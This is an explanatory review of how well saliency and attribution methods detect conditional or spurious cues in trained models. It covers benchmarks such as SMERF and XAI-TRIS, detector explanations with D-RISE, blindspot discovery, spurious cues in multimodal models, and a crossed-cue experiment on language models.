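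For the crossed test, the engineer also has to consider how the side effects of her edits combine. Of the four pictures, one has no edits, two have one edit and the last has two. The side effects cancel in the interaction if each edit shifts the model's score by the same amount, but not if the first edit shifts it more than the second does. For example, a model that used only the bat, but answered no to any edited picture, would output 1, 0, 0 and 0, and she would find an interaction of 1 between two objects that the model ignores.

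She can avoid this by making the same number of edits to all four pictures. Where an object is supposed to stay, she covers an equal area of background or has the editor reproduce the region unchanged. The reversal in the person's effect is also harder to produce by accident. Under the bat rule, covering the person in a picture with a bat and no glove changes the answer from no to yes. A grey box that only made bats harder to recognise could not cause that change.

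## Do saliency maps recover a conditional cue when the right answer is known?

When a saliency map and an object-removal test disagree about a network trained on photographs, the error could be in either the map or the edit, because nobody knows for certain what rule the network follows. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the rule themselves. Their benchmark, SMERF (Simulated ModEl Reasoning Evaluation Framework), combines small artificial pictures, networks trained to follow the chosen rule, and a list of the objects that a correct map should highlight in each kind of picture.

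Earlier benchmarks also had known answers, but only for rules about a single object. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) trained models for which some features were known to matter more than others, and found that some methods were more likely to overstate the importance of the features that mattered less.

### The bat rule in boxes and letters

The pictures in SMERF are 64 by 64 pixels, with up to three white objects in random places on a black background. The objects are a large box of 10 by 10 pixels, a small box of 4 by 4 pixels, and a letter. The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, which gives twelve groups of pictures.

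Kim and colleagues let the small box stand for the hitter, the large box for the glove and the letter B for the bat. Under the rule they call Complex-CR1, the answer for a picture with a small box is yes if there is also a large box and no if there isn't. Without a small box, the answer is yes for a B and no for an A. This is the rule "glove if there is a person, otherwise bat", with the letter A meaning "no bat". The table shows each group's number and its label:

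| Boxes in the picture | No letter | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1: no label | 2: no | 3: yes |
| Small box only (person) | 4: no | 5: no | 6: no |
| Large box only (glove) | 7: no label | 8: no | 9: yes |
| Both boxes | 10: yes | 11: yes | 12: yes |

Groups 1 and 7 have no label because the rule needs a letter when there is no small box. Kim and colleagues left these pictures out of training.

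They used six other rules. Two depend on a single object, either the large box or the letter. Complex-FR is the "both boxes" rule, which ignores the letter. Complex-CR2 is the bat rule with the boxes exchanged, so the large box is the person and the small box is the glove. Complex-CR3 and Complex-CR4 are versions of the mirror-image rule, in which the letter counts when one box is present and the other box counts when that first box is absent.

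For each conditional rule, Kim and colleagues trained a network on 15,000 pictures from each labelled group and tested it on 400 new ones from each. The network trained on the bat rule was at least 95% accurate in every group and 100% accurate in seven of the ten. The lowest accuracy for any rule and group was 90%. Because the groups include every labelled combination of objects, a network that had learned the simpler "both boxes" rule would have failed the test. The test covers only the network's answers, and networks with the same answers can have different attributions.

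### Scoring the maps

Kim and colleagues measured how much of a map's total attribution fell on the relevant objects and how much fell on the irrelevant ones. The rest falls on the background. They counted a map as a success if the relevant share was above 0.5, and as a failure if the irrelevant share was larger than the relevant one. A map with most of its attribution on the background may be neither a success nor a failure.

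They also used a more common score, *intersection over union*. It keeps only the map's brightest pixels, as many as the relevant object contains, and divides their overlap with the object by the total area the two cover. This score can miss a second bright object. In their example, every pixel of the relevant object has a value of 1 and every pixel of an irrelevant object 0.8. The score is perfect because the brightest pixels all belong to the relevant object, but the shares are 0.75 and 0.24.

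A relevant share of 0.5 is far above chance, since the two boxes together cover only 116 of the 4,096 pixels. But the share depends on object size. If every pixel in both boxes had the same attribution, the large box would get more than six times as much in total as the small one. Kim and colleagues therefore also compared the average attribution per pixel. In some groups under the complex rules, this average was much higher for irrelevant objects than for relevant ones, so size alone does not explain the poor results.

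### What the maps highlighted

Kim and colleagues tested 15 versions of ten methods. On the two single-object rules, most methods had an average relevant share above 0.5. The exceptions were the plain gradient and three closely related methods: SmoothGrad, DeConvNet and guided backpropagation. Even the better methods did worse as the number of objects in the picture increased, although the extra objects were irrelevant to the rule. Only one version of DeepLIFT succeeded on both rules in every group that contained relevant and irrelevant objects.

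On the five complex rules, the relevant share fell for every method. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network one layer at a time, averaged only about 0.5. Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values, dropped further. The only method to succeed in every group under a complex rule was LRP-ε, a version of LRP, on the "both boxes" rule. When Kim and colleagues used the overlap score instead, every method averaged below 0.5 on the complex rules.

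The networks for the complex rules were larger, because smaller ones could not learn these rules well enough, and this difference in size could have affected the comparison. But Kim and colleagues found the same drop with AlexNet and VGG16, two widely used image networks. They also trained networks to withstand small changes to the images designed to alter their answers. This improved the plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps on the single-object rules, but all methods still did worse on the complex ones.

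The results for Complex-CR2 vary widely between groups of pictures. Most methods succeeded on pictures with only the small box, where the network should use the letter. When the large box was present, with or without the small one, the letter was irrelevant and every method failed. Thirteen of the 15 methods did worst on pictures with a large box and a B, which correspond to a person holding a bat with no glove visible. Kim and colleagues mark only the large box as relevant in these pictures, but most methods attributed more to the letter.

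This weakens the proposal to compare scores across many photographs. An engineer who splits her photographs by whether a person is present can detect the rule change only if the bat's scores fall when the model stops using the bat. In these tests, most methods highlighted the letter whether or not it determined the answer. The comparison is a little unfair, because the only competing box in the successful group covers 16 pixels. Kim and colleagues also did not report whether the letter's attribution fell at all when the large box was present, even if it stayed too high.

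Kim and colleagues illustrate the practical difficulty in their conference slides by showing four models' maps of the same picture and asking whether any of the models relies only on the letter. Two do, one relies on the large box, and one relies on both boxes. In the paper, the maps from integrated gradients highlight nearly every object under all seven rules. These are selected examples, and Kim and colleagues did not test whether people could tell the models apart, but the maps' resemblance is a problem for the reader under any definition of importance.

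Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds. The networks were still right on at least 93% of pictures under every rule, but each method's relevant share in its worst group was far below 0.5, even for the single-object rules. Random-noise backgrounds lowered the scores less. Kim and colleagues conclude that the results on black backgrounds are roughly an upper limit for real images. This is plausible for busy scenes, but the stadium results are weaker evidence about conditional rules, since a map can fail just by spreading its attribution over the crowd.

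### Which objects are relevant?

All of these scores depend on which objects Kim and colleagues marked as relevant. Their choice follows the wording of the rule. For the bat rule, they mark both boxes when both are present, the small box when it is the only box, and the letter when there is no small box. An engineer who tests models by removing objects might ask instead which removals would change the label. The two standards can be compared for every labelled group with more than one object:

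| Group | In the picture | Marked relevant | Remove small box | Remove large box | Remove letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Small box, A | Small box | same label | – | same label |
| 6 | Small box, B | Small box | label changes | – | same label |
| 8 | Large box, A | Letter | – | same label | no label |
| 9 | Large box, B | Letter | – | same label | no label |
| 10 | Both boxes | Both boxes | no label | label changes | – |
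| 11 | Both boxes, A | Both boxes | label changes | label changes | same label |
| 12 | Both boxes, B | Both boxes | same label | label changes | same label |

In group 11, removing either box changes the label, so the standards agree. In group 12, removing the small box leaves a large box and a B, but the answer is still yes. Kim and colleagues still mark the small box as relevant because it determines which cue counts under the rule.

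This disagreement cannot make a good map fail. If a map of group 12 highlighted only the large box, as it should under the removal test, its relevant share would be 1. Removing an object that Kim and colleagues mark as irrelevant never changes the label, so a map that fails by highlighting such objects is wrong by both standards.

Group 5 is awkward for both standards. The answer is no because there is a person without a glove. Removing the person or the letter does not change the answer, and only adding a large box would. The main reason for the answer is that an object is missing from the picture, so a map has nowhere to show it.

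In groups 8 and 9, removing the letter produces a picture without a label. The network still outputs something, but no output is right or wrong. Swapping the letter for the other one does change the label, so it makes sense to count the letter as relevant. But swapping is a different edit from the removal used elsewhere in the test.

Shapley values are a more serious problem for the benchmark's standard. Suppose each object counts as one feature and the network outputs "no" for pictures without a label. In group 12, the large box then scores ½, the small box 0 and the letter ½, as in the bat photograph with all three objects. The relevant share is exactly 0.5, which is not enough for a success, although the Shapley values are correct. If the network instead output "yes" for pictures without a label, the scores would be ½, −½ and 0, and all the attribution, measured by absolute value, would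 fall on relevant objects.

Whether a perfectly calculated Shapley value is judged correct can therefore depend on how the network responds to pictures it never saw in training. Integrated gradients has a similar problem because its usual baseline for images is solid black, and SMERF's background is also black, so the baseline is exactly a picture from group 1.

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, suggest another standard. They look for the smallest sets of inputs that are enough to determine the answer. There can be more than one such set, and Group 12 has two. Both boxes together are enough for a yes, whatever the letter. A large box and a B are also enough, because the answer is then yes with or without a small box. A map that highlighted the large box and the letter would match the second set, but Kim and colleagues would penalize it for highlighting the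 letter.

Even a single logical operation can have several correct explanations. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) considers a formula that is true when exactly one of its inputs is on. If three are on, any two of them are enough to show that the formula is false. On the related question of how researchers choose the right answer, *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that gradients are the wrong standard for methods that divide a model's output among its inputs, since these methods are not meant to measure the effect of a small change.

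Some of the failures in SMERF could therefore be disagreements about what importance means, particularly in group 12. Two results are hard to explain this way. One comes from the "both boxes" rule. Under this rule, removing either box from a picture with both changes the answer, and the letter never matters. Shapley values also give each box ½ and the letter 0. All the standards agree, yet every method except LRP-ε scored below 0.5 in at least one of the two groups that contain a letter and both boxes.

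The other is the group on which most methods did worst under Complex-CR2, a large box with a B. Removing the box changes the network's output from no to yes, but removing the letter doesn't change it. If the network outputs no for a blank picture, the Shapley values are −½ for the box and ½ for the letter, which are equal in size. If it outputs yes, they are −1 and 0. The letter's attribution should therefore never be larger in size than the box's, but in most of the maps it was.

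### Other tests with known answers

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) introduced a benchmark that includes a pure interaction. Each picture contains a T and an L made of square blocks, and each shape is either lighter or darker than the background. The right answer depends on whether the two shapes match in brightness. Neither shape predicts it alone, because the light and dark versions of each are equally common in both classes. The trained networks were right on at least 99.9% of the pictures. A correct saliency map should highlight both shapes.

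Clark and colleagues tested 16 methods across all their tasks and found no single best one. On this task, when the background noise was smooth, a simple edge-detection filter outperformed nearly all of them, even though it uses only the picture and not the network. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which estimate the patterns a network responds to, did best. Clark and colleagues suggest this is because these two methods learn both shapes, which appear in every picture in the task. A good score therefore doesn't show that a method has detected the interaction.

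The matching task also differs from the bat rule because both shapes matter in every picture. In SMERF, the relevant objects change from group to group, which makes it a harder test for a conditional cue.

Clark and colleagues also define importance differently. They count a feature as important only if it is associated with the right answer in the data, alone or together with other features. A patch of background might help a network correct for the lighting without being associated with the answer. They count highlighting that patch as an error, even though changing it could change the network's output. This standard is sensible for someone who wants to learn about the data, but an engineer who needs to know what her model uses would want the map to show the patch.

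*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of the uncertainty about training by setting the weights of small networks by hand. In one test, which is close to conditional reliance, a number gets one weight when an on/off feature is 0 and another when it is 1, much as a customer's salary might affect a credit score differently depending on age. The benchmark provides expected scores for this test and for formulas that use only "and" or only "or". Users can also build a network for any combination of "and", "or" and "not", which would include the bat rule, but the benchmark gives no expected scores for the general case.

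Schwenke and Atzmueller also examined saliency methods using logical formulas, and none of the methods captured all the necessary information in every scenario. They report that scores for pairs of inputs were more useful for distinguishing logical relations. This supports the case for pair scores, though their data were much simpler than images.

### When nobody has named the cue

In SMERF, Kim and colleagues knew which objects to check. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case in which the person reading the map does not know what the spurious cue is. They used X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. They then confirmed that adding the cue to other pictures made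 the model choose that class at least 85% of the time. For comparison, they trained normal models that almost never responded this way.

When a picture contained the tag and the model relied on it, the maps usually highlighted the tag. For the hand X-rays, the similarity between the maps and an ideal map showing only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 across four methods, where 1 means identical. But the maps also highlighted the tag when the model did not use it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient's maps resembled the ideal map slightly more when the model ignored the tag (0.76) than when it relied on it (0.71).

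These false alarms matter for the bat rule. In a picture of a glove on an empty bench, the model detects the glove but does not use it. If the map highlights the glove anyway, the engineer cannot tell from the map that the model uses the glove only when a person is present. Adebayo and colleagues compared different models rather than varying the context within one model, so their results are only indirect evidence of this problem.

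Adebayo and colleagues also compared maps of pictures without the cue, since an engineer's test pictures might not include it. They conclude that these maps gave no reliable warning about the tag or the stripes. For three of the four methods, the maps from the normal and the tag-dependent models had similarities of only 0.32 to 0.42, which they would call weak to moderate. But an engineer with only one model could not see this difference, and it would not identify the tag anyway, because the tag is not in the picture. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable, concluding that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues.

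Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use. Participants who did not know about possible spurious cues gave the cue-dependent model a median rating of 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, so none of the explanations led them to reject it conclusively. When the researchers told a separate group about possible cues, people who saw saliency maps still gave the model a median rating of 3. Only people who saw scores for named concepts, such as the cue itself, rejected it, with a median of 2.

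A conditional cue should be harder to find than the ones in this study, because the engineer needs test pictures that contain both the glove and a person, and has to notice that the person matters too.

### Newer networks and methods

Kim and colleagues tested methods from 2013 to 2017, all on convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters. Many newer image models are vision transformers, for which researchers have developed other attribution methods. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of SMERF on vision transformers or with these newer methods. Its results are therefore evidence about older tools, and the newer ones could be better or worse at recovering a conditional cue.

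Known-answer tests in general have been slow to cover newer networks. *HiLRP* (2026), which proposes a method for vision transformers, notes that the established benchmarks FunnyBirds and CLEVR-XAI provide known answers mainly for convolutional networks. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) tests newer work on XAI-TRIS, but it focuses mainly on background features that maps wrongly highlight and does not test rules whose relevant objects change with the context.

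Large recent comparisons usually rely on the outline of the labelled object instead. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 methods on eight convolutional and transformer networks, and one of its tests uses object outlines for 1,000 ImageNet pictures. *DAVE* (2026), which presents another method for vision transformers, evaluates it using boxes around the objects and also measures how the model responds when pixels are deleted. Like the COCO test that Tsang and colleagues used, the outline and box tests would penalise a map for correctly highlighting a spurious cue. The deletion test avoids this problem, but it checks only how well the map ranks the pixels.

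Repeating SMERF would not require much computing power. Kim and colleagues ran the original experiments on a machine with a single consumer graphics card, and they published their code.

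## Do trained models use cues conditionally in practice?

The SMERF networks follow the bat rule because Kim and colleagues trained them to. The evidence does not settle whether ordinary training on photographs produces such a rule. Researchers have found many cues that matter on average in trained models, and a few results suggest that a cue's effect depends on a third factor. But none of the studies described here shows the full glove pattern in a detector trained in the ordinary way, or in a classifier.

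To show that a model uses a cue conditionally, a researcher would need three findings about that model: removing the glove changes the answer when a person is present, removing it makes no difference when nobody is present, and in that second case the answer depends on the bat. Most studies only compare pictures with a cue to pictures without it. For example, SPIRE's tennis-racket result is an average over whatever else the pictures contained.

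### Objects without their usual company

Singh and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence of an average effect. They trained a standard classifier on a version of COCO with 171 categories and picked the 20 that depended most on a particular companion, as skis do on a person. They measured mean average precision, which is high when the classifier ranks pictures that contain an object above pictures that don't. It scored 66.2 when the objects appeared with their companions and 24.5 when they appeared without them.

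Part of this gap comes from the measure, average precision, which tends to fall when there are few right answers to find. Pictures of an object without its companion are rare (29 training pictures show skis without a person, compared with 2,209 with one). Suppose a classifier finds half of the skis in a test set and raises 20 false alarms. If the set has 1,000 ski pictures, 500 of its 520 "ski" answers are right. If the set has only 20, 10 of its 30 "ski" answers are right, although the classifier is just as good at spotting skis. The gap was also measured on the 20 most dependent categories, so it is weak evidence about a typical category.

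Rarity cannot explain everything, though, because a different training method raised the score for skis without people by 24.2 points on the same test pictures.

That method treats context as useful when it is present. It splits the network's final features into two halves. When one of the 20 objects appears without its companion during training, the method holds one half at its recent average, so the network learns from that picture only through the other half. Otherwise, it learns through both. Across the 20 categories, the score without companions rose to 28.8, and the score with them barely changed, at 66.0. However, the finished network always adds both halves' contributions, whatever the picture contains. Singh and colleagues did not test whether a companion's effect varied with a third object, and they left relationships beyond pairs to future work.

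### A glove, a person and a field

Of all the pairs that Singh and colleagues listed, baseball gloves depended most on their companion, people. Plumb, who also led the SPIRE study, examined this case more closely with Johnson and colleagues in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022), where the glove is the target and the person is the possible spurious cue.

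They took a COCO classifier's internal features for every training photograph containing a glove and reduced them to a two-dimensional map that places similar photographs close together. They coloured each point by the classifier's confidence that the photograph contained a glove, then looked at what the low-confidence regions had in common.

The classifier was less confident about gloves without people, as expected. But it was also less confident about some groups of images that showed gloves with people, including people away from a baseball field and black-and-white team photographs, so a person in the picture was not enough for high confidence.

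Two kinds of rule could produce this result. The classifier might count a person as evidence of a glove only when there is a field, which would be conditional reliance. Or it might add up evidence from the glove, the person and the field, and reach high confidence only when all three are present. Telling these apart would require splitting the gloves without people by whether there is a field. If the person's effect were the same with and without a field, on a suitable scale, the additive rule would be enough to explain the result. COCO has only 19 gloves without people, by the training count given earlier, so each group would contain only a handful.

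The absence of a field may not be the cause of the lower confidence either. Photographs near the away-from-field group on the map also had lower confidence, and almost all of them showed fields. Plumb and colleagues raise a similar doubt about cups. Their classifier did poorly on cups in sports stadiums, but this may be because those cups cover only a few pixels once the software shrinks the picture.

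Splitting a weak group can also change the explanation of an average effect. Hohman and colleagues reported in 2019 that an ImageNet model relied on the hands holding a tench to recognise the fish, which suggests that the model would do badly on tench without people. To check this, Plumb and colleagues collected new pictures from Google Images. The model recognised 40 of 40 tench that people were holding, 39 of 40 in nets and 35 of 40 underwater. It seemed to have trouble with underwater pictures rather than with missing hands. This is only moderate evidence, because with 40 pictures per group, all five mistakes on held and underwater tench would fall in the same group about 5% of the time even if the two were equally easy to recognise.

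The pattern is different in their ImageNet library example, where the model was less able to recognise a library from a single bookshelf than from several bookshelves or from people near bookshelves. By this description, a person helps when there is one shelf but may add little when there are several. That would be an interaction in probability, but a model that only adds up evidence would show the same pattern once its confidence was close to 100%. ImageNet also has a separate "bookcase" class, so some of the single-shelf pictures may have had doubtful labels.

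These examples are good candidates for a crossed test. They come from researchers browsing a map and describing what they saw, and Plumb and colleagues report a check on new pictures for the tench but not for the gloves.

### Failures that take two objects to describe

Several automatic methods search for weak groups like these, which the researchers call *blindspots*. Most of them group pictures by a network's internal features and look for groups with many errors. To test these methods on models with known failures, Plumb and colleagues deliberately mislabeled some COCO training pictures.

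In one example, a classifier is trained to detect whether a picture contains an animal, but every training picture of an elephant with a person is labelled "no". If the classifier learns this pattern perfectly, it recognises elephants alone and horses with people but misses elephants with people. Adding a person then changes the answer for elephants but not for horses, so the person's effect depends on which animal is in the picture.

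The researchers counted a failure as discovered if a method returned groups in which at least half the pictures belonged to it, and if those groups together covered at least half of it. Across 65 models with one to three planted failures each, the average discovery rates were:

| Method | Planted failures discovered |
|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 48% |
| Domino | 38% |
| Spotlight | 14% |
| Barlow | 9% |

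These rates combine failures involving a single object, such as "zebras", with failures involving two, such as "elephants with people" or "bicycles without a backpack". In a separate comparison, each model had only one planted failure, so the number of failures could not affect the result. All four methods were worse at finding two-object failures than single-object ones.

The bat model's failures would be even harder to find. It misses a bat when a person is present and a glove is not, so describing this group of pictures takes three objects. PlaneSpot, the method Plumb and colleagues introduced, examines only pictures that contain the target, so it would not find the model's other failure, which is detecting a bat when a fielder has a glove but no bat.

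Because these experiments used wrong labels, they show what a network can learn, not what it usually learns. Another test, using artificial pictures, is more relevant to ordinary training. The researchers tried several ways to make 50 models fail on chosen combinations of shapes, colours and other properties. Mislabelling every picture of a combination always worked. Mislabelling half of them worked for 36 of the 50 models, and mislabelling 30% worked for 5. Leaving the combination out of training worked for none.

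So a network can handle a combination it has never seen, and the shortage of gloves without people in COCO does not by itself imply that a model has a special rule for them. But each combination in this test had five to seven properties, so the networks had seen many pictures that differed from the unseen ones in a single detail, whereas a photograph of a glove on a bench may differ from a game photograph in almost every way.

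### Detectors that use things outside the box

An object detector can put its box in the right place and still depend on something outside the box. In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues studied YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, two detectors trained on COCO. Their saliency maps suggest that the detectors used ski poles to find skis and the tap to find a sink. In one picture, a detector mistook a television for a microwave, apparently because of the television's surroundings.

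*D-RISE* covers random parts of a photograph and measures how closely the detector still reproduces a given detection. It divides the picture into a coarse grid, usually 16 by 16 cells, and keeps each cell visible with probability one half. It then runs the detector on the masked picture and finds the new box most like the original. The score multiplies the overlap between the two boxes by the similarity of their class probabilities and, for YOLOv3, by the detector's confidence that the new box contains an object.

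After 5,000 masks, each part of the picture gets the sum of the survival scores from the masks that left it visible. Dividing each sum by 2,500, the expected number of such masks, gives an average without changing the map's pattern.

The bat rule shows what this average can miss. Suppose a photograph contains a glove, a person and a bat, each mask hides or keeps whole objects, each with probability one half, and the detection survives whenever f equals 1. Half of the masks that keep the glove also keep the person, and under those the detection always survives. The other half hide the person, and under those it survives only if the bat is visible. The glove therefore scores ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75, and so does the bat. When a mask keeps the person, survival depends on the glove, which is visible half the time, so the person scores 0.5. A patch of grass also scores 0.5, the average over all masks.

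On the map, the person would look the same as the grass. Subtracting the background's 0.5 leaves ¼ for the glove, 0 for the person and ¼ for the bat. These are the rule's single-feature coefficients when absence is coded as −1. The person affects the rule's output only through the interaction terms, which the map leaves out.

Other photographs reveal more:

| In the picture | Glove | Person | Bat | Background |
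|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glove, person, bat | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Glove, person | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0.25 |
| Glove, bat | 0.5 | – | 1 | 0.5 |
| Person, bat | – | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the model misses the bat. D-RISE can still make a map because it accepts any box, including one the detector failed to draw. The person scores below the background because the model misses the bat in every mask that keeps the person. Maps of missed bats are therefore the best place to look for the person's effect, provided the reader notices that the person's region scores lower than the grass.

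An engineer could also recover the interaction from the full photograph without running the detector again. Instead of averaging over all the masks that keep the glove, she could group the masks by both glove and person:

| | Glove visible | Glove hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Person visible | 1 | 0 |
| Person hidden | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The glove matters only in the top row, so the table recovers the interaction that the usual map averages away.

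Real D-RISE masks hide small cells, which makes this grouping harder. If a person covers 20 of the 256 cells, only about one mask in a million hides all 20, so 5,000 masks would almost never remove the person. If a partly hidden person still counted as a person, the detector would rely on the glove in nearly every mask. The glove would then score about 1, and the bat would score about 0.5, like the background. To group masks this way, the engineer would need masks that follow the outlines of the objects.

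The calculation also assumes that the box stays in place when a mask hides the bat. A real detector may be unable to place a box around a hidden bat. If a detector reports only visible bats, and omits them when a person is present without a glove, its scores for the full photograph would be 0.75 for the bat, 0.5 for the glove, 0.375 for the background and 0.25 for the person. This detector also relies on the glove conditionally, since the glove matters only when a person is present, but it would never report a bat for a glove alone.

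Petsiuk and colleagues also planted a cue, putting a coloured dot at one corner of the bounding box of every fire hydrant and stop sign, and trained YOLOv3 on the marked pictures. Average precision on unmarked pictures fell by a relative 11% for hydrants and 13% for stop signs, so the detector could still find most of what it had found before. Yet a dot some distance from a hydrant could make it report a second hydrant in the background, and moving the dot inside the hydrant's box made the predicted box narrower. They did not test whether the dot's effect depended on another object.

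To find patterns shared across many pictures, they lined up the boxes in each category and averaged the maps. This worked for sinks because the tap is nearly always just above the box. It would work less well for a bat and a glove, which can lie in any direction from each other. They also clustered the maps, which is closer to a search for conditional cues because photographs with and without people might fall into different clusters. They report no anomalous clusters in COCO, though they found separate ones for animals facing left and right. The tap, the ski poles and the planted dot show that a detector can use context, but not that it uses one cue in one setting and another elsewhere.

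### Models that answer questions about pictures

Multimodal language models, which take pictures as well as text, also rely on cues. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) searches for these cues automatically. For each target object, GPT-4 suggests things that often appear with it, and a separate detector ranks a large set of photographs by how clearly each suggested cue appears. The researchers then ask the model under test whether the target is in each of the 100 COCO photographs that rank highest for the cue and the 100 that rank lowest. They repeat this for every cue and keep the one for which the model's answers differ most between the two groups.

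GPT-4o-mini recognised the target in 88.0% of COCO pictures when the target's strongest cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent, averaged over the object classes. For Qwen3.5, a newer model with nine billion parameters, the rates were 96.9% and 86.4%. The cues also produced false reports. In pictures without the target, GPT-4o-mini reported seeing it 11.2% of the time when the cue was present and 1.4% when it was absent.

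These are average effects, and choosing the largest of many differences tends to exaggerate the result. Hosseini and colleagues compared their differences with a random baseline and concluded that chance did not explain them. Errors by the ranking detector are also an unlikely explanation, because the differences closely matched those found when people labelled the cues by hand for 20 object-cue pairs. Pictures with and without a cue may still differ in other ways, such as the size of the target.

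The four GPT-4o-mini figures can also show whether the cue's effect depends on the target:

| | Cue present | Cue absent | Difference | Odds of "yes" multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target present | 88.0% | 67.6% | 20.4 points | 3.5 |
| Target absent | 11.2% | 1.4% | 9.8 points | 8.9 |

The cue has about twice as much effect when the target is present if the effect is measured in percentage points, but a larger effect when the target is absent if it is measured in odds. The direction of the interaction depends on the scale, so it is poor evidence of a conditional rule. The comparison is also rough, because Hosseini and colleagues selected the strongest cue separately for each row and used different photographs.

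SpurLens would find the glove in the bat rule but could easily discard the person, because it keeps the cue that improves recognition most. In pictures with a bat, the model always answers yes when nobody is there but misses some bats when people are, so people appear to make recognition worse. In pictures without a bat, the model answers yes only when a person and a glove are both present, so people appear to cause false reports.

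This suggests an easy way to look for context objects. SpurLens already measures both differences for its suggested cues, so an engineer could list the cues that lower recognition but raise false reports. She would still need edited pictures to confirm any of them, because natural photographs can show the same reversal by chance.

Hosseini and colleagues varied only one third factor, the wording of the question. Warning three models about the strongest cue by name left the difference in recognition roughly unchanged; for Llama 3.2, it went from 10.4 to 9.6 points. A more general instruction to describe the picture and beware of misleading backgrounds raised false reports by another model, LLaVA, from 12.5% to 24.6% when the cue was present and from 2.1% to 5.8% when it was absent. The cue's effect nearly doubled in percentage points, from 10.4 to 18.8, but its effect on the odds fell slightly.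 The new wording may simply have made the model more likely to say yes.

### Two cues in a language model

A text-only study includes the crossed comparison that the image studies lack. In *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict*, Lee (2026) asked six language models to give the only sleeping bag in a disaster to one of two injured people, one with a stiff hand and the other with ringing in the ears. Some prompts said that the person with the stiff hand was a surgeon and the other was a nurse. Some said that the person with the stiff hand had a medical report. The prompts included both cues, either one alone, or neither, and Lee ran each of these four versions 200 times per model.

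This is how often two of the models gave the bag to the person with the hand injury:

| Cues in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 5 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 161 (39 refusals) | 198 |
| Occupations only | 197 | 33 |
| Medical report only | 2 (194 refusals) | 200 |
| Both | 139 (44 refusals) | 2 |

If the cues had separate effects that added in log-odds, Claude would have chosen the person with the hand injury in 14.8% of the runs with both cues. It chose them in 69.5%. Adding the effects as probabilities gives a similar prediction, 80.5% + 18% − 79.5% = 19%, so the choice of scale matters little here.

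But the interaction mostly reflects whether Claude answers at all. Claude refused 194 times when the prompt included only the medical report, and most of those refusals became answers when the prompt also named the occupations. When Lee left out the refusals, only six answers remained for the report-only prompt, and the estimated interaction changed sign.

Llama never refused, so its result concerns the choice itself. Adding the effects in log-odds predicted a fraction of 0.503, but the observed fraction was 0.010. The size of this gap is uncertain because three of Llama's four counts are at or close to 0 or 200, where a few runs change the log-odds a lot. Adding the effects as probabilities predicts 0.175, which is much closer but still too high.

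The interaction was statistically significant in two of the five models that Lee could analyse, Claude and Llama, but with opposite signs. The sixth model could not be analysed because it gave the same answer every time. The study is a preprint by a single author, who also classified the responses, and the crossed test covers one scenario. It is reasonable evidence that ordinary training can produce models in which one cue changes the effect of another, but it gives little indication of how an image model would treat a glove. The result may also not hold from one release to the next. Lee had found that an earlier Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, responded to the prompt with both cues as Llama did, but Sonnet 5 did not.
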